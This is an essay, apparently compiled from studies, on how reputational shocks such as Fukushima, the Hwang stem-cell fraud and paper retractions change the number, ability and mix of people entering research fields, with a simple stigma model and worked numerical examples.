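# How reputational shocks to a research field change who chooses to enter it

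## What a reputational shock is and how people enter a research field

A reputational shock is a sudden public event that lowers the standing of a whole research field, not only of the people responsible. The event may be a fraud, an accident, a political attack or a failed promise. People already working in the field may lose grants, readers or jobs. The damage also extends to the field's future, because students and young researchers who have not yet joined have to decide whether they still want to.

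In December 2010, 1,903 people attended the Japanese nuclear industry's yearly recruitment fair in Tokyo and Osaka. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the generators at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant, and reactors there melted down. The next fair, in early 2012, drew 496 people, according to *合同企業説明会「原子力産業セミナー2013」ご報告* (2012), a report by JAIF, the industry association that runs the fair. The number of mechanical engineering students fell from 334 to 32, and the number of electrical and electronic engineering students from 338 to 58. Students of nuclear and energy subjects fell much less, from 234 to 172. JAIF's explanation was that carmakers and electrical manufacturers also wanted the mechanical and electrical engineers, so those students had other job options.

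A student who stayed away from the field in 2012 might have had several reasons. Stigma is the loss of esteem a person suffers for being associated with a discredited field, whatever their own conduct. An association effect occurs when people avoid a field because others will think less of them for being in it, even if its prospects are unchanged. A learning effect occurs when people avoid a field because they learned from the event that its prospects or findings are worse than they had thought, and they may well be right. Real decisions mix the two. The Jakarta Post's *Big challenges choosing a nuclear career in Japan* (2022) describes a recruit who learned that other candidates had pulled out because their families disapproved. Her own parents asked whether she would have to work at Fukushima Daiichi, and she explained that it would not affect her health. Their concern sounds at least as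 much like fear of radiation as like shame.

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, the economist Jean Tirole (1993) argues that outsiders see an individual's past behaviour only imperfectly, so they use the group's record to predict what that person will do. If they could see each person's record perfectly, the group's reputation would not matter. In Tirole's model of corruption, outsiders also distrust people who arrive after the misconduct, because they cannot tell them from the old members, and one bad period can leave the group distrusted for good. Tirole was writing about firms and whole societies. A young scientist has a public list of publications, which ought to weaken the effect among colleagues but will not help much with a parent or a voter who cannot read them.

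Entry means a person's first commitment to a field, such as choosing a degree, a doctoral topic, a first job or a first grant in it. It depends on places (the funded studentships, posts and grants open to newcomers) and on how many people want them. Composition is the mix of people in a field by ability, motive, background, nationality, age and intellectual approach. Selection is the change in composition that occurs when a shock puts off some kinds of people more than others. At the Japanese fair, for example, nuclear and energy students made up 12% of attendees in December 2010 and 35% in early 2012.

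### Four kinds of shock

Fraud, accidents, moral or political condemnation, and failed promises can all damage a field's reputation. An example of fraud is a 2005 paper in *Science* in which the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang and colleagues claimed to have isolated stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The paper was retracted within a year, and South Korea's government cut back its investment in stem cell research for five years (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014, *Retractions*). Fukushima is an example of an accident. For condemnation, *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) studied scientists after critics had publicly attacked their grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, as a waste of taxpayers' money. Failed promises led to the AI winter of the late 1980s, when funding for artificial intelligence and interest in it fell.

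The kinds of shock differ in how much a sensible newcomer should learn from them. A fabricated result is direct evidence about whether nearby findings are true. A reactor accident is evidence about how safe the technology is and how many reactors will be built, but it is hardly evidence about the physics. Failed promises are evidence, often accurate, about a field's prospects. Condemnation may carry no information about the quality of the research, which makes it the best place to look for a pure association effect, provided that the critics don't also get funding cut. Many events are of two kinds. Hwang's fraud, for instance, happened in a field that was already morally controversial.

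### The stages of entry

People commit themselves to a field in steps, and different people hold the decision at each one.

| Stage | Who decides | First figure to move | Time until trained people appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree subject | The student, often with the family; the university sets the number of places | Applications and new enrolments at the next intake | About four years, to a bachelor's degree |
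| Doctoral topic | The student and a supervisor, if someone funds the studentship | New graduate enrolments at the next intake | Roughly four to six years more, for master's and doctorate together |
| First post | The employer, choosing among those who apply | Applications, within months | Eight to ten years from starting university, for a faculty post |
| First grant | A funding agency and its reviewers | Applications at the next funding round | Later still, since the applicant usually needs a post first |

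The figure of eight to ten years comes from the National Academies' *The Status of U.S. Nuclear Engineering Education*, a chapter in a 1990 report by a National Research Council committee that surveyed US nuclear engineering departments. According to the chapter, a new student needs at least eight years, perhaps ten, to complete the bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees and qualify as a faculty member. Subtracting four years for the bachelor's degree leaves the four to six in the table. American students took specialised nuclear courses only in the last two years of the bachelor's degree, so an engineering student who heard of an accident before then could easily choose another major. Departments used the term "Chernobyl Class" for a graduating year that was smaller because students had chosen other majors after the Soviet reactor accident of 1986.

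Students can also enter a field after their first degree. The committee found that 45% of graduate students in nuclear engineering had majored in something else, most often mechanical engineering. A field that loses undergraduates can later make up part of the loss with students from neighbouring fields, but those students can also be the first to stay away, as happened at the Japanese fair.

Most students who entered Japanese universities in April 2011 had applied before the Fukushima accident, so the April 2012 intake was the first that could show its effect. That year the number of new undergraduates in nuclear departments fell by about 20%, and the total including graduate students fell by a little over 10%, according to *原子力人材育成の現状と文部科学省の取組みについて* (2012), a briefing by Japan's education ministry, MEXT. The ministry inferred that the accident had influenced school-leavers more than people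 choosing a graduate course. This may be because graduate applicants had already studied a related subject for years and had more to lose by leaving it.

A single shock therefore affects the labour market at least twice. Employers notice at once, when trained people who could work elsewhere stop applying, and again about four to ten years later, when the small student intakes from just after the event graduate. By then the public may have forgotten the event, and an employer could easily blame the second shortage on something more recent.

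The delay between enrolling and graduating also helps rule out some explanations. US master's degrees in nuclear engineering fell by about a third in 1979–80, soon after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. But many of the students due to graduate then had enrolled before the accident. Some may have left partway through, but much of such a quick fall must have resulted from decisions made earlier and for other reasons. Doctorates, which take longer, held steady at about 100 a year throughout the decade.

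A shock's effect on the ages of staff appears last. By 1987 the average nuclear engineering professor in the United States was 55.0 years old, against 46.8 for engineering as a whole. Only 17% of the nuclear faculty in the committee's own survey were 40 or younger. According to the committee, prospective students had turned to other careers after Three Mile Island, enrolments had fallen, and departments had largely stopped adding junior staff. The result is a cohort gap, a shortage of people in one age group after years of low entry. The gap also prolongs low entry to some extent, because a department with few teachers has less room to expand when students come back.

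### Four outcomes to measure

A reputational shock can change how many people enter a field, how able they are, what kind of people they are, and what they choose to work on. These outcomes can move in different directions. For example, a field could lose a fifth of its entrants and be no worse off if the missing fifth had been the least interested.

The most complete attempt to follow entrants in this way concerns a profession rather than a research field. In *Externalities of Financial Statement Fraud on the Incoming Accounting Labor Force*, Carnes, Christensen and Madsen (2023) used data on millions of US college students to test whether accounting frauds near students' homes put them off accounting. They measured how many students chose the major, their academic aptitude, values such as a leaning towards public service, and whether they later became Certified Public Accountants. They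 found that nearby frauds led to more entrants and stronger ones, the opposite of what stigma would predict. The entrants were also more public-spirited, which enrolment figures alone would not have shown.

Researchers can change which topics they study without leaving the field. Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists involved in the NIH controversy and surveyed 82. About half of the sample now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter had dropped entire topics. Only four reported moving to more secure jobs, so a count of people in the field would have shown almost no change. These were established researchers describing their own behaviour, so the figures do not carry over to newcomers.

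Ability is the hardest of the four to observe. The Japan Times' *Nuclear energy industry lacks new talent Fukushima fallout turns off graduates* (2017) reports the view of Kenta Kakitani, a graduate student in nuclear engineering at the University of Tokyo, that many talented students were going into artificial intelligence and aerospace instead. It also gives official figures, which show that the number of students entering nuclear-related departments fell only slightly, from 317 in fiscal 2010 to 298 in fiscal 2015. One student's impression is weak evidence, but it is compatible with these figures, because a department with more applicants than places can lose its best applicants and still fill every seat.

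### Why enrolment alone cannot show stigma

The number of places limits enrolment, and it changes for reasons other than student interest. Japanese universities had about 440 undergraduate places in departments with the word for "atom" in their names in 1984, about 60 in 2004 and about 120 in 2012. Counts of nuclear students over those years mostly reflect universities closing, opening and renaming departments. In the United States, the National Research Council committee thought that existing programmes could take between 1,650 and 2,000 graduate students, while about 1,400 were enrolled. The unfilled places suggest a shortage of willing students, but the committee estimated capacity from teaching staff and class sizes, and doctoral students also need stipends.

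A change in hiring can also produce a before-and-after difference in how many people enter a field, even without stigma. *Are Wall Street Careers Just the Luck of the Draw?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that 26% of Stanford business students who graduated two years before the 1987 stock market crash became investment bankers, compared with 17% of those who graduated two years after it. These figures reflect how many people the banks would take in a given year. In *The Making of an Investment Banker*, Oyer (2008) found that graduates who went straight to Wall Street were more likely to be working there later, so a bad year for hiring can by itself leave a lasting gap between cohorts.

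The fair of December 2010 is an unusual baseline for judging the accident's effect. Its attendance was a record, which JAIF's *合同企業説明会「原子力産業セミナー2012」ご報告* (2011), dated two days before the accident, attributes to the circumstances of that year. Openings per graduating job-seeker had dropped from 1.62 to 1.28 in a year, so students were anxious. News coverage of Japanese nuclear exports had raised the industry's profile, and the organisers had put up posters at about 600 college careers offices instead of 200. Attendance had been 525 in fiscal 2008, when Tokyo was the sole venue. According to JAIF, the Tokyo fair for students graduating in 2027 drew 239. That is almost exactly the turnout of fiscal 2007, three years before the record fair, though it suggests lasting damage if compared only with the 1,256 who came in Tokyo in December 2010.

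A comparison group is a set of people or fields that faced the same general conditions but not the shock. The researcher subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected field over the same period. If nuclear enrolments fall by 20% while other engineering enrolments fall by 15%, only five percentage points of the fall can be attributed to the accident. To study retractions, Azoulay and colleagues followed citations to 60,000 articles close in subject to a retracted paper and compared them with citations to 110,000 control articles from the same journals and periods. Carnes and colleagues looked at other college majors as well as accounting, and found that interest rose in business subjects but not outside business schools.

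The Japanese fair allows a rough comparison between students of different disciplines. Between the two fairs, the organisers moved the date from December to the end of January, after employers agreed to start recruiting later. That change applied to everyone, so it cannot easily explain why attendance fell by 90% among mechanical engineering students and by 26% among nuclear students. A change in publicity could explain some of the difference. For the 2012 fair, JAIF stopped advertising on a commercial job-hunting website, which about 40% of survey respondents at the previous fair had named as a way they had heard of it. Nuclear students could hear of the fair from their teachers and friends, so the change probably reduced attendance more among students from other disciplines. JAIF thought the effect was small because humanities students, whom it had not targeted, still came in fair numbers.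 That argument is reasonable but not decisive, and attendance at another industry's fair that winter would be stronger evidence.

Researchers need to choose the comparison group carefully, because people who leave one field may enter the field it is being compared with. Suppose that nuclear and mechanical engineering each normally enrol 100 students, and that an accident moves 20 from the first to the second. The gap between them is then 40, twice the number nuclear engineering lost. A more distant field avoids this problem but is less likely to share nuclear engineering's job market.

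Even a good comparison group removes only the influences that both groups share. If jobs and grants disappear only in the affected field, the comparison can't separate their effect from that of stigma, so the researcher has to measure them separately or find a case where they held steady. Kempner's is such a case, because the NIH defended every grant and withdrew none. The later Japanese fairs come close. The number of firms recruiting rose from 34 in fiscal 2012 to 59 in fiscal 2016, yet only 337 students came in fiscal 2015. A shortage of interested employers doesn't explain the low attendance, although students might still have doubted that the jobs would last.

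## How a loss of standing changes the decision to enter

Suppose a shock leaves a field's jobs, grants and findings exactly as they were and damages only its standing. Some people will still stay away, and a simple model helps to show which ones. In the model, a person enters the field if

interest − pay given up − (stigma × sensitivity) > 0

Interest is the value a person places on working in the field. Pay given up is what they could earn elsewhere minus what the field pays. Stigma is the same for everyone, and sensitivity is how much a particular person minds it. All the amounts use one scale, such as tens of thousands of dollars a year. An association effect works through the stigma term, while a learning effect lowers interest or expected pay in the field.

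### Where the terms come from

A compensating wage difference is extra pay that makes up for an unpleasant feature of a job, or lower pay that people accept for a pleasant one. The economist Sherwin Rosen, in *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets*, explained these differences by how workers are matched to jobs, partly by taste. People who mind a drawback least tend to take the jobs that have it. Jeffrey Carpenter and co-authors tested the idea in experimental labour markets where participants did real tasks for pay. Riskier firms had to offer higher wages, but the premium shrank once workers could move between firms, because they sorted themselves by their attitude to risk.

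Many scientists enjoy research enough to accept lower pay for it. Comparing different people can hide this, because the ablest may get offers that are better in every way. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) instead compared the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist received. Offers with more science paid less, even among jobs outside universities. The result depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

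The pay people give up by entering a field can rise without any scandal. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, a new postdoc (a researcher in a temporary post after the doctorate) on the NIH scale now earns $61,008, which is less than an earlier generation's $10,000 after adjusting for inflation. Only about 26% of academic postdocs in the life sciences get faculty jobs, and a growing number of young scientists want to leave. The pay given up also varies from person to person. *The national survey of academic researchers* (2026) found that earnings are much more unequal within fields than between them, so an average for a whole field would hide much of the variation.

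*Contextualizing Dirty Work*, by the management scholars Ashforth and Kreiner, uses "dirty work" for occupations that many people find physically, socially or morally repugnant. Prestige does not fully protect an occupation from this stigma, as the paper's examples of defence lawyers and lobbyists show. Events can also change an occupation's standing, as the 2007–09 recession did for investment bankers. The paper cites an argument that the stigma is "sticky", meaning that it can follow people after they leave. If that holds for research, a student who tries a discredited field for a year takes some risk even if they then leave.

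The model most similar to this one is in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) and covers jobs that people consider immoral. A worker accepts a job if the wage, minus effort and minus personal aversion times the job's perceived immorality, is at least as good as the alternative. The model predicts that such jobs pay more and attract the people who mind the immorality least. Adam Smith had suggested in 1776 that opera singers earned so much partly because of "the discredit of employing them in this manner".

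Schneider and colleagues found support for both predictions. In Swiss data, industries that people rated as immoral paid more, even after adjusting for many worker and job characteristics. In two laboratory labour markets, participants doing "immoral" work had to make a dishonest statement and reduce a donation to a good cause. This work persistently paid more than nearly identical neutral work, and participants who had shown less aversion to acting immorally in an earlier test were more likely to get it.

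The second experiment fixed the number of jobs, so refusing one could not reduce the total harm. Workers who took a job could pay to reduce the harm. People with stronger moral concerns were still more reluctant to take the jobs, which suggests that they wanted to avoid being involved, whatever the consequences. But taking a job meant doing something wrong themselves, and the experimenters disclosed who had taken one, so it is hard to separate guilt from embarrassment. A newcomer to a discredited field usually has nothing to feel guilty about. The experiments support the form of the model better than they support any particular estimate of how large the stigma is.

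### A worked example

In a simple example, 1,000 candidates differ in three ways. Half have strong interest in the field (6) and half have weak interest (3). Half are sensitive to stigma (1) and half are much less sensitive (0.25). Half are able and would give up 2.5 in pay to enter, while the other half would give up 2 because they would earn less elsewhere. Every combination is equally common, so there are eight groups of 125 people.

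| Interest | Ability | Sensitivity | Value with no stigma | Value with stigma of 3 | Enters despite stigma? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Able | 1 | 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 | 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 | Yes |
| 6 | Able | 0.25 | 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 | 3.5 − 0.75 = 2.75 | Yes |
| 6 | Other | 1 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Yes |
| 6 | Other | 0.25 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 − 0.75 = 3.25 | Yes |
| 3 | Able | 1 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 | No |
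| 3 | Able | 0.25 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 | No |
| 3 | Other | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 | No |
| 3 | Other | 0.25 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | Yes |

With no stigma, all eight values are above zero and everyone enters. With a stigma of 3, five groups enter, or 625 people. The able and the sensitive each make up two of the five groups, so their shares both fall from 50% to 40%. The strongly interested make up four, so their share rises from 50% to 80%.

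A loss of prospects would leave a different pattern. Suppose there is no stigma, but everyone's interest drops by 1.5 because they now think the field is less promising. All the weakly interested candidates stay away and all the strongly interested ones enter. Of the 500 entrants, half are able and half are sensitive. A rise of 1.5 in outside pay would have the same effect. In this example, only stigma changes the share of sensitive people, so a researcher who measured sensitivity before the shock could distinguish stigma from the other explanations. If sensitive people tended to be less interested, a loss of prospects would reduce their share too, and the test would need to allow for that.

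### Why average ability can fall or rise

The fall in ability depends on one group, the able candidates with weak interest and low sensitivity, who stay away by a margin of only 0.25. If able people gave up 2.2 instead of 2.5 by entering, this group would enter and the able share would remain at 50%. The fall also depends on the size of the stigma.

| Stigma | Entrants | Able | Strongly interested | Sensitive |
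|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 875 | 43% | 57% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 750 | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 625 | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| 3.75 | 500 | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 250 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Average ability goes up and down because whole groups of 125 leave at once. The changes would be smoother with real people, who differ by small degrees. Still, a larger shock doesn't necessarily make entrants less able on average, and we can't infer much from a study of one shock about the effect of a shock twice as large.

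Average ability can also rise above its starting level. This happens if there are still 500 strongly interested candidates, but 400 of them are able people and 100 are others. With no stigma, everyone still enters, and half are able. With a stigma of 3, the 400 able people with strong interest enter, but the 100 with weak interest do not. Among the others, the 100 with strong interest enter, along with 200 of the 400 with weak interest. Able people then make up 57% of the 700 entrants. In this version, average ability rises whenever able people make up more than two-thirds of the strongly interested.

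Economists have studied this problem since A. D. Roy's 1951 article on workers who choose between hunting and fishing. Hotz (2011) explains in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection* that each worker has some skill at both but can practise only one, and picks the one that would earn them more. The average hunter's income is therefore a poor guide to what a fisherman would earn by hunting.

*Self-Selection and the Earnings of Immigrants* (Borjas, 1987) applies Roy's model to the decision to emigrate. The result carries over to entering a research field, with the field in place of the destination country and the best alternative job in place of home. Let k be the spread of earnings in the field divided by the spread in the alternative, and let ρ be the correlation between what people would earn in the two. On average, entrants can earn less than the norm for the field if k is smaller than ρ, and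 more if k is larger.

When k is smaller than ρ, a cost of entry that takes the same share of everyone's income further lowers the average ability of entrants, because the people it just deters are better than the typical entrant. When k is larger than ρ, the cost raises the average. Suppose pay in research is half as spread out as in industry, so that k is 0.5. If both reward the same talents and ρ is 0.8, a uniform stigma lowers the ability of entrants. If research rewards talents that industry hardly values and ρ is 0.3, the same stigma raises it. Borjas called the second pattern, in which people are below average at home but above average where they go, "refugee sorting".

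Borjas assumed that earnings follow a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale. Heckman and Honore (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, showed that most of the main results of Roy's model hold for a wider class of distributions, but also found counterexamples. A bigger difficulty is that migration costs differ between people. Borjas noted that this leaves his conditions unchanged unless the costs are too strongly correlated with earnings, but in practice they may be. His theory implied that migrants from Mexico to the United States would be mainly low earners, because incomes are more unequal in Mexico. *International Migration, Self-Selection, and the Distribution of Wages*, a study of Mexican migrants, found that they were more educated than the people who stayed. Lower migration costs for educated people could explain this.

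So it matters a great deal whether able people mind stigma more or less than others do. Rosen gave a reason to expect that they mind it more. In a 1986 passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Labor Economics* (2012), he wrote that workers with greater earning capacity would "spend" some of it on better conditions at work, and a good reputation is one such condition. If every able candidate in the worked example had a sensitivity of 1 and everyone else had 0.25, 750 people would enter and only a third would be able. But able people may mind stigma less, because an able scientist can build a personal record that partly replaces the group's reputation, as Tirole's theory implies. With the sensitivities reversed, 500 would enter and half would be able. Neither argument settles the matter, and the answer may well differ between a student with no publications and a professor with many.

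### When places are scarce

Everyone who wanted to enter the example field could do so. Most research fields have limited places, so the number of entrants is the smaller of the number of applicants and the number of places.

Suppose there are 400 places and, with no stigma, 1,000 people apply. With stigma of 3, 625 apply, so enrolment stays at 400, but the quality of the intake probably falls. If universities can identify able applicants perfectly, they filled all 400 places with able people before the shock. Afterwards only 250 able people apply, so the other 150 places go to weaker candidates. If universities instead choose by lottery, the able share of the intake falls from 50% to 40%. Universities that are good at selecting students therefore lose more when strong applicants stay away.

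Suppose a funding cut reduces places from 400 to 300, but nobody's opinion of the field changes. Enrolment falls by a quarter, and with perfect selection, the field still takes only able people.

With stigma of 3 and 700 places, applications fall by 37.5%, but enrolment falls by only 11%, from 700 to 625. Applications are therefore a better measure, but an imperfect one. Borjas pointed out that immigration quotas make migrating harder, since people must spend time and effort competing for visas. Similarly, students may not bother to apply when they expect few places, so a funding cut can look like a loss of interest.

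Flat pay after a scandal doesn't prove that there was no stigma, even though a field that had become less attractive should have to offer more. Many stipends follow a fixed scale, and Lang and Majumdar (2003), in *The Pricing of Job Characteristics When Markets Do Not Clear*, showed that compensating wage differences need not appear at all when workers have to search for jobs and the market has frictions.

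### How the damage can feed on itself

Stigma may deepen after the initial shock, because outsiders also judge a field by the people who join it. Ashforth and Kreiner describe a loop in low-status occupations in which outsiders look down on the work because marginalised people do it, and then look down on those people because of the work. Their cases concern class, gender and ethnicity, so applying the idea to scientists is a plausible extrapolation. If talented students visibly avoid a field, it will seem less respectable to the next group of students.

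In the example, 500 able people entered each year before the shock. Suppose that every 100 below that number in one year adds 0.3 to the next year's stigma, on top of the 3 caused by the shock.

In the first year stigma is 3, and 250 able people enter. The shortfall of 250 raises stigma to 3.75 in the second year, when 500 people enter, only 125 of them able. In the third year stigma reaches 4.125 and total entry falls to 250. Entry stays at that level because the number of able entrants has stopped falling.

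If the public later forgets the original event, only the stigma from the shortfall remains, which is 1.125. That is low enough for 750 people to enter, and in the following year everyone does. But if the loop is stronger, so that each 100 missing able people add 1 to stigma instead of 0.3, stigma falls only to 3.75 after the event is forgotten. At that level 125 able people enter each year, which is just few enough to keep stigma at 3.75, so the field never recovers without outside help. These numbers are invented, but they show how a temporary shock could have permanent effects, as in Tirole's model of group reputation, if the loop is strong enough.

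Advisers can strengthen this effect. A professor or careers officer who thinks a field is risky may steer students elsewhere before they have formed their own view, and may be most careful with the best students, who have the most to lose. If advisers dissuade half of the 250 able people who would have entered at a stigma of 3, the intake falls to 500, of whom only a quarter are able. The effect is the same whether the students mind the stigma themselves or only their advisers do, but a survey of the students would miss the advisers' influence.

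Advice can also work the other way. Ashforth and Kreiner argue that local cultures can make stigmatised work seem normal. They cite a North Carolina study that found school districts in counties with high tobacco production were less likely to adopt tobacco-free policies. Students already in a department in the affected field hear the field's own view of events every day. This, along with their narrower job options, may help explain why nuclear students kept coming to the Japanese recruitment fair.

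Recruiters in stigmatised occupations adapt in a similar way. For *Congruence work in stigmatized occupations*, Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues interviewed managers in 18 occupations, including animal control and corrections. The managers looked for people with an affinity for the work and gave them a realistic preview of the stigma. This should reduce early departures, but it also means that employers as well as applicants select for low sensitivity to stigma.

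A field's members may respond to a loss of standing by defending themselves in public. In three studies of employees dealing with customers, reported in *The catch-22 of countering a moral occupational stigma in employee-customer interactions*, Mikolon, Alavi and Reynders found that active attempts to manage a stigma could unintentionally reinforce it in outsiders' eyes. A scientist explaining an experiment to students may do better, but a campaign to improve a field's image could plausibly put some people off.

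### Does stigma leave only the committed?

After a scandal, people often console themselves that the field has lost its careerists and kept the people who really care. This idea has a respectable theory behind it. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) asked why religious groups with strange and demanding requirements can thrive. In his model, members benefit from one another's participation, so the group suffers when half-hearted people share the benefits without contributing much. Stigma keeps these people out by making membership more of a burden. The remaining members may be better off overall, even though they bear that burden too.

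A research field resembles such a group in some ways, since its members rely on each other's data, reviews and ideas. But a field also needs enough people to do the work, and much of its value goes to outsiders. A smaller, more enthusiastic field may be more pleasant for its members but produce less for everyone else.

The worked example partly supports the claim. With stigma of 3, the strongly interested rise from half the entrants to 80%, but their number stays at 500, and their share rises only because 375 other people no longer enter. The remaining 125 entrants have weak interest. They enter because they give up little pay and don't much mind what others think, and outsiders can mistake that indifference for commitment.

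More stigma doesn't always increase the share of entrants who are strongly interested in the subject. Raising stigma from 3 to 3.75 lowers that share from 80% to 75%, because it drives out able, sensitive people who care about the subject, while the 125 with weak interest still enter. The entrants are all strongly interested only when stigma is 4 or more, and by then only 250 people enter.

The claim fails completely if the people who care most about a field also care most about its standing. This could easily happen in a field that attracts people who want to do good. Suppose every strongly interested candidate has a sensitivity to stigma of 1.5 and every weakly interested one has 0.25. At a stigma of 3, strongly interested candidates would lose 4.5 by entering. Entering would otherwise be worth only 3.5 or 4 to them, so none of them enters. The only entrants are 250 weakly interested, less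 able candidates.

If the field raises pay so that everyone gives up 1 less by entering, while stigma is 3, then 750 people enter and half of them are able, the same share as before the shock. The strongly interested share drops from 80% to 67%. An employer who raises pay to offset stigma recovers some of the lost ability but also attracts more people who come for the money.

Even so, people who don't mind stigma may not behave badly once they enter a field. Schneider and colleagues were surprised to find that workers hired for immoral work chose to reduce its harm more often than workers hired for moral work chose to increase its benefit. They cautiously suggest that the higher wages may have made people feel they could afford to reduce the harm, or that they were making up for having taken the job.

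Commitment can also develop after entry. Ashforth and Kreiner (1999), in *How can you do it?*, argue that stigma encourages a strong group culture, in which members find positive meanings in the work and give less weight to what outsiders think. Someone who finds the members of a discredited field unusually devoted therefore can't conclude that the stigma selected for devoted people, because they may have become devoted after they joined. A strong group culture may also make members slower to accept fair criticism, which matters if the field lost its standing for a good reason.

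## What retractions do to neighbouring research

After *Science* published Woo-Suk Hwang's paper on cloned human stem cells in May 2005, scientists around the world began trying to repeat and extend the work. Within a year, an investigation at Seoul National University found that Hwang had faked the results (Bryan Walsh, *South Korea*, in *Time*). Azoulay and colleagues open their study of retractions with this case. Some researchers left the field and others moved to neighbouring topics. Several years passed before anyone seriously explored some of the paper's other ideas, such as obtaining stem cells from unfertilised eggs. In late 2007, a Harvard team showed that some of the Korean group's lesser claims had been useful.

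Accounts differ on how much Korean research suffered. Azoulay and colleagues report the five-year cut in government investment, but *Between Fraud and Hope*, a study of the Korean field after the scandal, describes continued government funding and only a temporary halt in publications. Both could be true if funding fell but never stopped. Korean officials also complained that *Science* was avoiding the country's scientists. The journal printed two papers by South Koreans in 2006, both submitted before the scandal, according to *Hwang scandal hurt Korean scientists* (2007), a United Press International report. If the officials were right, the stigma attached to the country as well as the field, but Korean scientists may simply have submitted fewer papers.

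Some of Hwang's rivals saw an opportunity. Evan Snyder of the Burnham Institute in California told Scientific American that "the field is wide open" and planned to continue with similar research. This is a single case with no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of those who left would have left anyway.

### A comparison across 1,104 retractions

Azoulay and colleagues collected 1,104 biomedical papers that journals had retracted by 2009, and worked out why. The findings still stood in 202 of them, which were retracted for reasons such as plagiarised text or the journal printing an article twice. The findings were in doubt in 289 papers and invalid in 589, where the cause was usually fake data and otherwise a serious mistake. The researchers couldn't find a retraction notice for the other 24.

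The researchers defined the field around each retracted paper using PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature. Professional indexers give almost every PubMed article standard keywords, and an algorithm finds the articles whose keywords overlap most. The average field contained about 60 earlier articles. The researchers left out any article that shared an author with the retracted paper, so distrust of that author could not explain a loss of citations.

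The control articles were the ones printed immediately before and after each related article in the same journal issue. The statistical model was, in simplified form:

expected citations = exp(β × related × after + effects of the article, its age and the calendar year)

Taken together, the retractions reduced citations to articles in the affected field by 5.7% relative to control articles, measured from the year after each retraction. This figure comes from e^β − 1, where the estimated coefficient β is −0.059. Before the retractions, citations to the two groups followed the same trend, which makes the comparison more convincing.

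| Group | Change in yearly citations to related articles |
|---|---|
| All retractions | −5.7% |
| Findings still sound | +4.1% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Findings in doubt | −8.7% |
| Findings invalid | −6.2% |
| Invalid, deliberate deception | −7.8% |
| Invalid, honest mistake | +1.6% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Invalid, fast-growing field | −14.4% |
| Invalid, other fields | −3.4% |
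| Invalid, related article had cited the retracted paper | −14.8% |

The retracted papers lost 69% of their citations. Each related article's proportional loss was roughly a tenth as large, or about 0.17 citations a year. Over a whole field, this added up to about 75 citations, equivalent to deleting one paper from the top 7% by long-run citations.

The loss kept growing for as long as the researchers could follow it, through 2011. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) also found that its measure of harm more than doubled between the first year and the fifth among biology papers linked by citation to retracted work.

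Articles closest in subject to the retracted paper lost the most citations, as did those published in the three years before the retraction. Older articles lost few. Articles that the retracted paper had cited gained about 6%, probably because the people who stayed in the field returned to its earlier foundational work.

*A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (Shuai, Moulinier and colleagues, 2016) examined 2,659 retractions across all disciplines and found that the damage did not spread to papers that cited the retracted work or had similar references. It also found almost no tendency for topics with high retraction rates to have fewer papers later.

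Their method would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Azoulay and colleagues report. They followed only one citing paper per retraction and compared medians. The median citing paper received five citations after the retraction, so a 6% loss would be 0.3 of a citation. Their ten topics included "cancer", "protein" and "gene", which are too broad for one fraud to affect. Still, the disagreement suggests that the damage is local and that a single retraction rarely harms a whole discipline.

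### Fewer papers and grants, but perhaps not fewer people

New papers and grants fell much more than citations. For the retractions with invalid findings, Azoulay and colleagues compared 565 affected fields with 1,076 control fields. After a retraction, the number of new papers per year was 27% lower than expected from the control fields, with a margin of error from 11% to 39%. The number of articles closest in subject was 35% lower. The number of NIH grants fell by 68%, and their funding by 74%. The losses were similar in leading and lesser journals, and they grew over time.

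These fields were tiny, however, averaging about four papers a year, so a fall of 27% is about one paper a year. A biologist can leave such a field by asking a different question in the next experiment, without changing laboratory. Students choosing a degree or a doctoral programme are choosing a much larger field.

The estimate for funding also depends partly on the estimate for papers, because the researchers could count a grant only if it led to a paper in the field within three years. If a scientist with a grant stopped publishing on the topic, the grant dropped out of the count even if the NIH kept paying it. The funding data ended in 2007, and half of these retractions happened in 2004 or later, so most of the evidence about money covers only a few years.

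If the reported fall in funding is accurate, it makes the fall in papers harder to interpret, because less money means fewer research positions. But other scientists advise the NIH on which grants to award, and they may have cut funding because of the same doubts or stigma that put researchers off.

Azoulay and colleagues use "entry rate" to mean the number of new papers in a field, which does not measure how many people enter it. A professor who has studied the topic for twenty years may write a new paper, while a new doctoral student may publish nothing for several years. The 27% figure could therefore reflect a collapse in recruitment, or no change in recruitment at all if the same people wrote fewer papers on the topic.

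Separating the papers by author would help show who enters a field after a retraction. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died at the peak of their abilities. They counted papers by the dead scientists' collaborators separately and found that these fell steeply. A study of retractions could similarly count papers by people who had never published in the field, though some of them would be established scientists from other fields.

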